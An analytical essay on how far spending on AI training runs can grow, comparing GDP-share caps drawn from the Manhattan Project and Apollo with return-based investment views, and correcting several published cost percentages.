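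The remaining limit was coordination between processors. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, and a single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG took up 280 graphics processors in 35 servers. The processors must keep exchanging results, and as their number grows, they spend more time waiting for data from each other. Lohn and Musser call this communication "arguably the main impediment" to larger models.

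Lohn and Musser's own figures support that ranking. They estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would cost at least $200 million to train, and one with 100 trillion parameters a little over $2 billion, which is less than the National Ignition Facility cost. In January 2022, they therefore had little reason to think that money would stop the next generation of models. But the estimates soon proved too low. After DeepMind's finding about training text, Lohn raised the estimated cost of a well-trained trillion-parameter model from about $25 million to about $650 million.

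### Slower growth and the case for talent

Lohn and Musser thought growth in compute would probably slow rather than stop suddenly, and that better algorithms would compensate for only part of the slowdown. Between 2012 and 2018, improved algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute behind the largest models rose 300,000-fold. They expected more of the progress to come from specialized systems. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which needed only 16 TPUs for a few weeks and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

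They argued that if compute could no longer drive progress as it had, a government would gain more from skilled researchers than from outspending its rivals on computing. They therefore recommended more support for AI and computer science education, more US visas for AI researchers and more effort to attract immigrants. They wanted the National AI Research Resource, a planned US programme to give researchers access to computing and data, to offer technical training as well. They also urged the owners of large models to let vetted outside researchers use them where this was safe, so that a few rich organisations wouldn't control the field.

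CSET later questioned the view that compute was the main bottleneck in AI, citing a survey of more than 400 researchers. Lohn notes that most of them weren't building the general-purpose models that need extreme amounts of compute. Their answers are good evidence about what would help the field as a whole, but weaker evidence about whether a country could afford to be outspent on the largest models. The advice on education and training would be sensible even if compute kept growing quickly. The advice against trying to outspend rivals depends much more on the forecast, because whoever can pay for the next large run still has an advantage when growth is slower.

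## Manhattan and Apollo shares of GDP as the cap

A government that thought its security depended on AI might pay much more for a training run than a company could take from its research budget. To guess how much more, several analysts have used the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb for the United States between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo programme, which ran from 1960 to 1973 and put astronauts on the Moon. These are the two best-known cases of a rich state paying to reach one technical goal as fast as it could. The American economy is many times larger now, so the analysts take each project's cost as a share of GDP and apply that share to today's economy.

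### The case for the comparison

Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), give the fullest argument for using the Manhattan and Apollo projects' shares of GDP as the cap. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. They think the first country to build it could gain geopolitical dominance, and that a government aware of this might treat AGI as the United States once treated the atomic bomb. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, a share equal to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020.

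They consider large science projects a poor guide to such an effort. LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, cost less than $33 million a year to develop, and the ITER fusion reactor was expected to cost just under $2 billion a year to build. Even the International Space Station, the most expensive single object in history, cost $11–15 billion a year. Some of these projects were arguably comparable to the bomb or the Moon landing as feats of engineering, but none had the same geopolitical urgency.

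Military budgets indicate how much governments will spend on projects they see as urgent. The United States expects to spend about $16 billion a year on the F-35 fighter for 60 years, though Levin and Maas describe it as an evolutionary improvement on earlier aircraft. By their figures, training GPT-3 cost less than a full load of missiles for one F-35 plus the helmet the pilot uses to aim them.

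Money helps only once researchers know what to build. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the problem into separate engineering tasks. Physicists had done this by 1942, so a huge budget could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage in AI a "runway", and the $80 billion a year is what a state might spend to get through it quickly. They don't use the figure to predict when compute will stop growing.

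"Roadmap to a Roadmap" (2020) argued that AI had probably not reached the runway, citing low spending as part of the evidence. No AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. The paper also judged that the private sector could not afford a project on the Manhattan Project's scale. Like Carey, it used research budgets to measure what companies could afford. Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025, though not all of it was for AI, exceeded the $80 billion that the paper envisaged a state spending.

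### Carey's 1% of GDP

Two years earlier, Carey had used the same two projects to estimate the most that any actor could spend on one experiment. He considered the US government the richest actor, and he put the Manhattan Project's cost at 1% of annual GDP and NASA's during Apollo at about 0.5%. He supposed that the government could spend 1% again, which was $200 billion in 2018.

Going from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.3 tenfold increases. At Carey's published growth rates, the trend would reach $200 billion in 4.9 to 6 years, between spring 2023 and the middle of 2024. Carey argued that nobody could sustain the trend after that unless the economy changed drastically, and that even the government could sustain it for at most one year beyond the five Brockman had predicted.

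On Carey's assumptions, the $200 billion run would use between 100,000 and 1.5 million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about 2×10^28 to 2×10^29 operations. The upper figure assumes that chips get ten times cheaper every four years, so the same budget buys more compute but spending takes longer to reach $200 billion.

### Cotra's long-run limit

Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI also includes a limit of 1% of GDP, but for a different purpose. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra starts from a $1 billion training run in 2025 and asks how much a company might spend by 2040 if it believed it could train a transformative model.

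Cotra based her answer on company finances. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. She thought the largest companies could quickly put tens of billions into a project if it was lucrative enough. They could also borrow, and a company worth about $1 trillion might raise 10–50% of its market value, or $100–500 billion. She expected these companies to grow faster than the economy if AI kept improving, so by 2040 one of them might be able to spend hundreds of billions on a single project.

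Only part of that money would pay for the final training run. Cotra estimated that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final run, so she put the run at about $100 billion. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounds to two. Her model uses a doubling time of 2.5 years, which, if held constant, gives the $64 billion in 2040 mentioned earlier.

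Cotra assumed that spending on one run could rise to about 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and would then grow with that economy at 3% a year. If spending doubled every 2.5 years without slowing, it would reach 1% of US GDP in about 2047. In her model, growth slows as spending approaches this megaproject limit, so the limit has little effect until well into the 2040s. She predicted no stall in the 2020s. Carey's cap was the same share of GDP, but he expected spending to reach it about twenty years sooner because he assumed that costs would rise five- to eightfold a year.

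Cotra used national GDP as the measure because it had more reference points, but she was quite uncertain about the choice. When a reader objected that multinational companies depend on the world economy more than on any one country's, she replied that she had considered using a share of world output. She had then wanted a smaller percentage, because coordination across the whole world would probably be weaker than within something the size of a nation. The reader estimated that switching to world output would allow at most two or three more doublings, or four to six years at a two-year doubling time. Cotra also thought it might be possible to work out a limit from a firm's expected profit instead.

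Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs followed Cotra in treating 1% of US GDP, by then $233 billion, as an important threshold, and forecast when the most expensive training run would cross it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports a comparison with later data in which Cotra's growth rate for spending was close to correct, though she had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. This is evidence for her reasoning about company finances, but it doesn't test the 1% limit, because spending in her model had not yet reached it.

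### What the two projects cost

The percentages used for these caps are inconsistent. The best place to check them is Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Stine compared the two projects with government energy research to assess whether they were good models for it.

| Programme | Total cost, 2008 dollars | Average per year, 2008 dollars | Share of federal outlays, peak year | Share of GDP, peak year |
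|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took the same share of GDP but different shares of federal outlays (everything the US government spends in a year), because government spending was much larger relative to GDP during the war. According to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2006, Historical Tables*, federal outlays were 41.9% of GDP in 1945 and 17.9% in 1966, when Apollo spending peaked.

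Stine's percentages for Apollo match these figures. In 1966 the program cost $3.0 billion and the government spent $134.5 billion, which gives 2.2% of outlays and 0.4% of GDP. Her percentages for the Manhattan Project fit 1944 or 1945, when 1% of outlays was a little over 0.4% of GDP. They don't fit 1946, which a note to her table gives as the peak year, because outlays had fallen to 24.8% of GDP by then. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the year of highest spending. The note probably has the wrong year, but the 0.4% is consistent with outlays in 1944.

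Carey's 1% comes from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. They wrote that the Manhattan Project's three-year cost of $2 billion was nearly 1% of GDP in 1945. GDP that year was about $221 billion, so the figure is correct, but it divides three years of spending by one year of output. Carey describes it as peak spending, but peak annual spending was less than half that share of GDP.

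His 0.5% for Apollo covers all of NASA. A third of the $4.5 billion he counts for 1966 went to activities other than Apollo.

Lohn and Musser cite Stine's report for a figure of 2.2%, which they mistook for Apollo's share of GDP. With the correct share, their estimate of $450 billion a year falls to about $80 billion. The error matters because Apollo is their only comparison that shows what a state will spend under pressure from a rival.

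Cotra's percentages are harder to explain. She puts the Manhattan Project's cost over five years at 1.7% of one year's GDP, and Apollo's cost over its four peak years at 3.6%. By Stine's figures, four years of Apollo cost at most 1.6%, and all fourteen years cost $19.4 billion, or 2.6% of 1966 GDP. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion was about 1% of 1945 GDP. If spending doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach a limit of 0.4% of GDP in about 2043 and a limit of 1% in about 2047.

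Some later writers have used the right share. An April 2025 article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, compares the two projects as models for a government AI programme and says each consumed about 0.4% of GDP annually, equivalent to $100 billion now. Spending reached that share only in the peak year. Apollo's average annual cost was less than half its 1966 cost.

### What the corrections change

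With the corrected shares, the trend ends sooner. The table shows Carey's calculation and Lohn and Musser's with a cap of 0.4% of GDP, first with their other assumptions unchanged and then with slower growth in costs.

| Calculation | Date with the original cap | Date with a cap of about $80 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, as published | Spring 2023 to mid-2024 | End of 2022 to end of 2023 | 5–7 months earlier |
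| Carey's starting cost, with costs growing 2.4-fold a year | Late 2029 | Late 2028 | 1 year earlier |
| Lohn and Musser, as published | October 2024 | February 2024 | 8 months earlier |
| A $19.2 million model in October 2021, with costs doubling every ten months | Late 2033 | Late 2031 | 2 years earlier |

As with the other caps, errors of this size hardly matter at the assumed growth rates. Lohn and Musser also expected the trend to break before spending reached their Apollo figure.

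One could also defend Carey's $200 billion by treating an AI experiment as the equivalent of the whole Manhattan Project, rather than of its most expensive year. The right comparison would then be the project's total cost, about 1% of one year's GDP. But the same reasoning applied to Apollo gives 2.6%, or more than $500 billion in 2018, which would make Carey's dates about half a year later. The choice between peak and total spending therefore matters about as much as the mistake does.

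A larger problem is that Carey compares two kinds of cost. His $10 million figure for AlphaGo Zero is the cost of using hardware for one experiment, while the Manhattan Project's budget was money paid out, most of it not for research. In Brookings's breakdown, the Los Alamos laboratory and the research and development line together account for $144 million of the $1.89 billion spent through 1945. The project's main expense was the industrial plant that produced uranium and plutonium.

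The closest equivalent in AI is the purchase of a huge cluster. If the government spent $200 billion on chips and trained a model on them for three months, the run would use up about 8% of their value, or $16 billion, before energy. If the limit applied to the full purchase price, Carey's trend would reach it 15 to 18 months earlier than he calculated. The government could rent the chips instead, but for a three-month run to cost $200 billion, someone would have to own about $2.5 trillion worth of them, an eighth of US GDP at the time.

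### How much the two budgets say about a maximum

Both projects succeeded, so their costs show what success required, and nobody knows how much more the United States would have paid. The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was fifteen times as high. Congress did not stop the project as costs rose. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of War discouraged members who asked about it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about what the money was for.

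That history gives little reason to think 0.4% of GDP was a deliberate limit. Total federal outlays were 43.6% of GDP in 1944, and the bomb took about 1% of those outlays. If the project had cost twice as much, it would still have been a small part of the war's cost.

Spending on nuclear weapons also rose once the bomb existed. Allen and Chan write that it averaged 30% of defence spending from 1947 to 1952, and that defence was 15% of GDP in 1952. Carey multiplies these to get 4.5% of GDP and applies the result to several years. But defence can't have been 15% of GDP for the whole period, since all federal outlays were only 11.6% of GDP in 1948. If the 30% held in 1952, nuclear weapons' share of GDP that year was roughly ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Carey mentions the 4.5% in a note but doesn't use it. If he had, his cap would have been $900 billion and his dates nine to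 eleven months later.

Other cases suggest that a state might spend much less. President Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the "moral equivalent of war", but federal energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the peak share for either Manhattan or Apollo. The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, spent about $100 million a year pursuing something close to AGI. Levin and Maas say that its managers misjudged how close they were to AGI.

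The Manhattan Project and Apollo are good evidence that a rich state will sometimes spend 0.4% of GDP on one technical goal, but they do little to show that it won't spend more. The share isn't a typical value either, because choosing the two most famous successes leaves out programmes that governments funded less generously.

### Who was buying

Stine had a more basic objection to using the two projects as models. The government was the customer for both. It wanted a bomb and a Moon landing, and did not need to sell anything afterward. The eventual customers for energy technology are private companies and households, so a programme succeeds only if they want to buy what it produces.

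Whether a project's product has to compete commercially affects how long its funding lasts. The government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry found too risky. Its product had to compete with oil, and it closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. The atomic bomb had no commercial competitor, so a cheaper alternative could not have ended the Manhattan Project.

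The goals differed too. Building a bomb or landing on the Moon is a single task, and everyone can tell when it is finished. Federal energy research had to make the country's energy supply more diverse, produce something commercially viable and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Funding for all three programmes rose and fell quickly. Apollo still met its goal, although its spending peaked three years before the first landing.

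AI could fall on either side of this distinction. A secret government programme to build AGI before a rival, the case Levin and Maas describe, would resemble the Manhattan Project, with the state as the customer and a definite goal. A company that trains models to sell is like Stine's energy firms. If its customers are willing to pay, it has a reason to keep training new models, and neither the cost of the atomic bomb nor the cost of a collider limits its spending.

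Cotra bases her spending path to 2040 on the cash and borrowing power of companies, which would invest because a transformative model could be extremely profitable. But she bases the cap, 1% of GDP on a training run, on Manhattan and Apollo, whose only customer was the government. Companies approaching that cap would have their strongest commercial reasons to spend more, and the two megaprojects give no reason why they would stop there.

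Carey's use of the share is more consistent, because he applies it to the government and gives companies a separate cap. But he assumes that the government can always outspend companies. That was reasonable in 2018, when he measured companies by their research budgets, but the assumption fails if investors are willing to put a larger share of the economy into AI than taxpayers put into Apollo.

### From a limit to a budget

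In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Epoch AI then published *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which estimates what such a project could achieve. Berg and Ho start from the same shares of GDP as the earlier authors, but they treat them as a budget and ask how much compute it would buy. They neither recommend nor predict such a project.

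They assume that the US government starts the project, pools the private sector's computing resources and invests a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They take 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, about $122 billion in 2025, and 0.8% for the Apollo period, about $244 billion. Their main calculation uses the higher figure, which, like Carey's 0.5%, covers all of NASA.

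Suppose the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% of the money going to hardware, and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. At the end, the project trains one model on all of its chips for 100 days. The chips run at 40% of their maximum speed and use low-precision arithmetic, which doubles the number of operations they can do per second. The training run uses 1.2×10^29 operations in total.

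Berg and Ho check this against Nvidia's sales. They forecast the company's revenue from AI chips, take the share that goes to the United States and assume the project gets nearly all of that hardware. The project would then have the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough to carry out about 3×10^29 operations in 100 days.

They conclude that the project could complete a run of about 2×10^29 operations by the end of 2027, a headline figure that lies between the two estimates. The run would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the most compute-intensive model when they wrote. An earlier Epoch AI report had asked whether ordinary growth could produce a run of about that size by 2030, so the project would reach that size roughly two years sooner. The figure is also close to the top of the range that Carey's assumptions implied for a $200 billion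 experiment in 2024.

Using Apollo's own 0.4% of GDP instead of NASA's share would halve the budget and reduce the first estimate to about 6×10^28 operations. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that reduction equals about five months of growth.

In Carey's accounting, the budget is much larger than the cost of the training run. Over three years the project would buy nearly $600 billion of hardware, about 2% of one year's GDP. A 100-day run would use up at most about $50 billion of the hardware's value at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues estimate, and the rest would remain available for other models.

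Berg and Ho examined electricity more closely than any other obstacle. They estimate that a single site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, much of it for data centres, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. The power plants might cost $8 billion, a small part of the budget. Berg and Ho therefore expect chips to limit the project before power does.

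They are less confident about the politics and the timing. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might lead a government to start such a project, but it could also cut off the chip supply. The extra demand could also raise chip prices. Developers usually run many smaller experiments before they attempt a much larger model, and more spending can't easily shorten the time this takes. A run 500 times larger than any before it would skip several of the usual steps.

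Berg and Ho found that the plan's budget of $244 billion a year was in line with a simple extrapolation of what American companies were already on course to pay Nvidia. The government's main contribution would be to put the chips under one organisation. They estimate that this would bring the largest training run forward by about a year, even without other substantial help.

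## The opposing view: training as investment that must earn a return

The companies that were buying chips on the scale of Berg and Ho's imagined government project wanted to sell what the chips could produce. The view opposed to fixed caps is that such a company's spending on a training run depends on the income it expects from the model and how much money it can raise before that income arrives.

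Spending still has a limit, which rises when customers pay more for AI or capital gets cheaper, and falls when a product disappoints. Research budgets still matter for training runs without customers, like AlphaGo Zero's.

### Early versions of the argument

The 2018 post that started the debate contained a version of this view. OpenAI noted that companies used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models for users rather than to train new ones, so they could switch chips to training, or buy far more, "if sufficient economic incentive exists". OpenAI didn't estimate how large that incentive would have to be.

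Cotra came closer to a method when, discussing her 2020 forecast with a reader, she sketched how to replace her limit of 1% of GDP with one derived from profit. The forecaster would estimate how much a transformative model adds to the world economy, which follows from the definition of "transformative". They would then estimate how much of that gain the developer could keep and how large the leading AI company would be by then. These estimates would give the most that a rational firm should invest. She thought there was plenty of room for such a projection, but her model kept the limit based on GDP.

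Such a limit depends heavily on guesses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model adds 2% to US output, or about $600 billion a year in 2025, which is far less than a transformative model would add. If the developer keeps a tenth of that as profit for five years, the profit is worth about $230 billion today at a 10% cost of capital. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of building the model, the project is worth $23 billion. Carey's cap for the US government is a little below $230 billion, and his cap for a company is a little below $23 billion. When costs grow 2.4-fold a year, lowering the assumed chance of success from certainty to one in ten brings the limit forward by 2.6 years.

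The reader doubted that profit would set the limit and expected some of the funding to be "irrational". For example, a good part of the value Microsoft captured has gone to global development, because an owner it enriched chose to spend his money that way. If the money for transformative AI came from a budget for altruism or exploration, spending could exceed what profit would justify. Cotra agreed that this was possible but thought companies were more likely to spend too little, since the technology could be more profitable than any before it and they might not be able to raise enough capital.

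A minority in the 2022 forecasting tournament also expected spending to depend on the value AI creates. Hadshar quotes one team's argument that companies had barely begun to make money from advanced AI, and that new value would attract funding for more complex projects. The team gave this as a reason spending might exceed its own median forecast, which was only $25 million for 2024. Another team reasoned that models in 2050 might account for a large fraction of world GDP, in which case it would make sense for a company or a state to spend very large sums.

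Some forecasters with low estimates also reasoned from returns, but expected little profit from further spending on training. One suggestion was that companies had foolishly spent too little a few years earlier and were now reaching diminishing returns, so cheaper hardware would mostly offset the cost of the bigger models they wanted. Reasoning from returns therefore does not by itself lead to a high forecast, because forecasters can disagree about how much AI will earn.

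### What Alphabet charges at once and what it charges later

Capital expenditure reduces a company's profit more gradually than research expense does, and in the meantime the company can use its data centres to train other models or serve customers. Managers can therefore approve a cluster that costs more than their annual research budget if they expect it to pay for itself.

Alphabet shows how far the two kinds of spending can diverge. The table compares its 2017 results (Alphabet, 2018) with those in its annual report for 2025.

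| | 2017 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $110.9 billion | $402.8 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Research and development expense | $16.6 billion | $61.1 billion | 3.7-fold |
| Capital expenditure | $13.2 billion | $91.4 billion | 6.9-fold |
| Depreciation of property and equipment (with write-downs in 2017) | $6.1 billion | $21.1 billion | 3.5-fold |
| Cash from operations | $37.1 billion | $164.7 billion | 4.4-fold |

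Alphabet's research expense was 15% of revenue in both years, while its capital expenditure rose from 12% to 23%. An analyst who had correctly assumed in 2018 that research would keep the same share of revenue would still have missed most of the growth in Alphabet's spending on computing.

Only part of the $91.4 billion was for AI, and a much smaller part was for training. Alphabet says it invests to meet demand from users and business customers and to support its own research, but it doesn't publish how much goes to each. It reported a $16.8 billion operating loss for 2025 on activities outside its separate businesses, mainly because of shared AI research. That loss is about as large as the whole research expense Carey used for his cap.

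Spreading a cost over several years doesn't reduce it. Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 exceeded its depreciation by $70 billion. If the company had charged all of its purchases at once, as it does salaries, its operating income would have been about $59 billion instead of $129 billion. That $70 billion will reduce profits in later years, whether or not the data centres earn anything.

The cash has to be available immediately, though, and Alphabet had plenty. After capital expenditure, it had $73 billion left from the year's operating cash flow. It paid shareholders $55 billion through dividends and buybacks, and raised another $37 billion by issuing debt. Its managers could have bought many more chips if they had expected enough income from them.

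### A $10 billion cluster

Suppose a company buys a cluster for $10 billion, uses it for five years and throws it away. A three-month training run takes up a twentieth of that time, so its share of the purchase price is $500 million. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, the share would be about $800 million if the chips were new. The company can use the other 57 months to train more models or run the ones it has for paying users.

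The company has to recover the $10 billion and also pay the people who put up the money. If they require 10% a year, the income needed in each of the five years is

$10 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $2.64 billion.

Over five years, the cluster must earn $13.2 billion after electricity, staff and other running costs, of which $3.2 billion is the investors' return. Three months on the cluster must therefore earn about $660 million, somewhat more than the $500 million in hardware costs for that period.

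If the expected income were halved to $1.32 billion a year, the company would take in $6.6 billion over five years and never get its money back. Allowing for the 10% return, those receipts are worth only $5 billion at the time of purchase, so buying the cluster would lose $5 billion. The company's research budget is the same in both cases, so a cap based on that budget would treat them the same way.

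The table shows how the maximum the company should pay depends on its other expectations. Each row changes one of these and keeps the rest the same.

| Expectation | Most the company should pay for the cluster |
|---|---|
| $2.64 billion a year for five years, with a 10% cost of capital | $10 billion |
| Twice the income | $20 billion |
| Half the income | $5 billion |
| No income in the first year | $7.6 billion |
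| A working life of four years | $8.4 billion |
| A 15% cost of capital | $8.8 billion |

The result is much more sensitive to sales than to the cost of capital or the life of the chips, at least within these ranges. Sales are also the hardest of the three to forecast.

The timing of bad news also matters. If income halves after the company buys the cluster, it should keep the cluster running as long as the income covers the running costs, because switching it off won't recover the $10 billion. But it shouldn't buy another cluster at that price. Training could therefore continue for years on hardware that nobody would have bought with better information, and the drop in income would show up late in data on training compute.

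If, as in the example, a three-month run uses up a twentieth of a cluster's value, a run at Carey's company cap of $20 billion needs a $400 billion cluster. Alphabet had $102 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2017, so it would have run out of money for chips long before one such run cost as much as its research budget. To get anywhere near the cap, it would have had to convince investors that the cluster would earn a return.

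### Working backwards from investment to expectations

If expected income determines how much companies invest, their investment should indicate how much income they expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Wachter and Wachter (2026) make this inference for the five largest American investors in AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

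Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α,

where K is capital, z is productivity and α, which they set at one third, determines how much output depends on capital. Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Companies keep investing until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require.

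For AI, Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 15% a year and depreciation of 25%, so the last dollar invested must earn 40 cents a year. The $10 billion cluster had to earn only about 26 cents per dollar because it had a lower cost of capital and a longer life. As long as these rates stay the same, the capital companies want rises in proportion to productivity, so companies that want twice as much must believe that productivity has doubled.

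The five companies' capital expenditure in 2022 was $155 billion. The model treats this as exactly enough to replace what wore out that year, which implies an initial stock of $620 billion. For 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter count $2,452 billion of investment. About $1.4 trillion of this replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining $1.05 trillion raises the stock to about $1.67 trillion. The increase in productivity that would justify this is

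(2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7.

The companies are therefore investing as if AI-sector productivity had risen 2.7-fold. If the true increase is smaller, some of the investment will lose money.

The assumed 15% return has no effect on the 2.7, because it applies both before and after the rise in productivity and cancels out. Depreciation does affect the result. If equipment lasted six years, as Alphabet generally assumes for its servers, the formula would give 2.3. The investment total is also uncertain, because three quarters of it consists of forecasts for 2026 and 2027. No company had issued guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter made their own estimates, which add up to a large further increase. If 2027 merely matched the forecast for 2026, the result would be 2.4. With six-year equipment as well, it would be 2.1, which still means the companies would be counting on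 productivity more than doubling.

Other simplifications make the estimate too low or too high. The model assumes that companies complete the whole expansion in the first year, but most of the real spending comes later, so what it buys has had less time to wear out. Correcting this would raise the estimate. Wachter and Wachter say that removing warehouses and offices from the 2022 figure would also raise it. But if companies are investing partly in anticipation of later breakthroughs, productivity has risen by less than 2.7-fold so far.

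The paper estimates that a single 2.7-fold rise would add about 5% to GDP by 2030 and increase the AI sector's share of output from about 3% to 8%. One more rise of the same size, in 2029 or 2030, would bring the gain to 20%, and two more would bring it to 58%. Wachter and Wachter give each further rise a 50% chance, to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The two larger figures are therefore scenarios, and only the 5% comes directly from the investment data. Even 5% is far above some economists' estimates based on the tasks AI can perform. The paper cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

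The paper has two gaps on the question of a spending cap. It assumes that investors will supply any amount of capital at the required return, so it accounts for expected income but not for whether companies can raise the money. It also combines all uses of the hardware, so its model allows for a company that spends $200 billion on data centres to serve customers but sees no point in a $10 billion training run.

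### When expectations are wrong

Investment shows what managers believe, but Wachter and Wachter say the belief may be false. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than later demand justified. If AI turns out to be less useful than its buyers hope, they will refuse to pay for more of it, and the companies that invested in it will face falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps bankruptcy. In that case, Wachter and Wachter write, the build-out would be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

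They find a more encouraging precedent in American railways. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Its owners eventually abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage, but only decades after the boom, when cars and highways had taken over much of the traffic and the railways had long since proved useful. The comparison is less reassuring for chips. Track can remain usable for decades before demand arrives, but the paper assumes that AI hardware lasts about four years, so a cluster built five years too early would reach the end of its life before it was needed.

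A return-based limit can still help forecast compute when companies are too optimistic about their returns. Companies spend according to the income they expect, so overconfident managers will train larger models than the eventual income justifies, and afterwards they will be unable to finance the next one.

### When rivals expect the same customers

Competition can push total spending too high even if nobody misjudges the technology. Suppose customers will pay enough to justify one $10 billion cluster, and two companies each expect to win all of them. Each company buys a cluster, so together they spend $20 billion when customers will pay enough to justify only $10 billion. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper in which the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that winner-take-all research races produce this kind of excess. They think the present build-out works the same way,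 because all five companies are building for overlapping markets.

To see how much this matters, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They correctly conclude that the expected gains are large even company by company, but this doesn't settle the objection. A company that planned to take its rivals' customers would want more capital even if AI had not improved at all, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that demand to a gain in productivity.

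Companies may also expect more from AI than their spending suggests, either because cautious managers pass up profitable investments or because a company with little competition holds back capacity to keep prices high. Cotra thought underspending was more likely than overspending, but she was imagining a model with enormous profits and a shortage of capital to build it. When several well-funded companies compete for the same customers, overspending seems at least as likely.

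### Can anyone test a limit that moves?

Carey's cap has an advantage over the return-based view because it can be clearly falsified. The cap fails if a company spends more than $20 billion on one experiment, but if spending rises past a limit based on expectations, the limit's defenders can say that expectations must have risen too. Wachter and Wachter's method has the same problem. For any increase in investment, it calculates a productivity gain that would justify it, so it assumes that expected returns limit spending and can't provide evidence that they do.

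After GPT-3 came out in 2020, some observers expected Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months. They argued that the model was plainly valuable and that its training had cost almost nothing by those companies' standards. Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to that size. One explanation at the time was that managers at the big companies didn't yet believe larger models would be so much better. This may well be correct, and it fits the view that beliefs about returns determine spending. But the explanation came after the fact, and anyone who had used the same view to forecast 2021 would have been badly wrong.

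A forecaster can make the view testable by committing to numbers in advance. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, for example, a $1.67 trillion capital stock must earn 40 cents on the dollar, or about $670 billion a year after running costs. If income stays far below that for several years while companies keep buying hardware at the same pace, either they are unusually patient or something other than expected returns is driving them. The test is slow and may be inconclusive, since a company can always hope for a better year. It also works only for companies with customers, because a state that wants AI for its own security is, in Stine's terms, the customer itself and has no sales to compare with the forecast.

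## What was spent by 2026, set against each cap

Carey's cap applies to the cost of one experiment, while the investment view covers everything a company buys in the hope of earning income from it. Whether a cap held therefore depends on which sum one compares with it: the amortised cost of a training run, the cost of buying its hardware, or all companies' AI investment in a year. By late 2026, Carey's $20 billion cap was far more than any training run had cost and roughly the price of the largest clusters. Four American companies' combined capital expenditure reached that amount every nine or ten days.

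GPT-4's amortised cost was $40 million, which had to grow 500-fold to reach $20 billion. Its acquisition cost was $800 million, which had to grow only 25-fold.

Amortised cost is the fairest test of most of the forecasts, because Carey and Cotra both estimated the cost of using hardware for a while, and Lohn and Musser used rental prices, which measure much the same thing plus the owner's profit. Acquisition cost measures how much somebody must raise before training starts. The yearly total measures how much of the economy goes into AI, but most of it has little to do with any single run.

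### Measured costs up to 2023

The most careful measurement of cost growth, by Cottier and colleagues, covers models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They started from a database of 796 notable models, kept the 276 from that period with an estimate of training compute, and selected the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. For each model, they looked up or estimated the price of the chips, servers and networking, then used it to calculate the amortised cost, including electricity.

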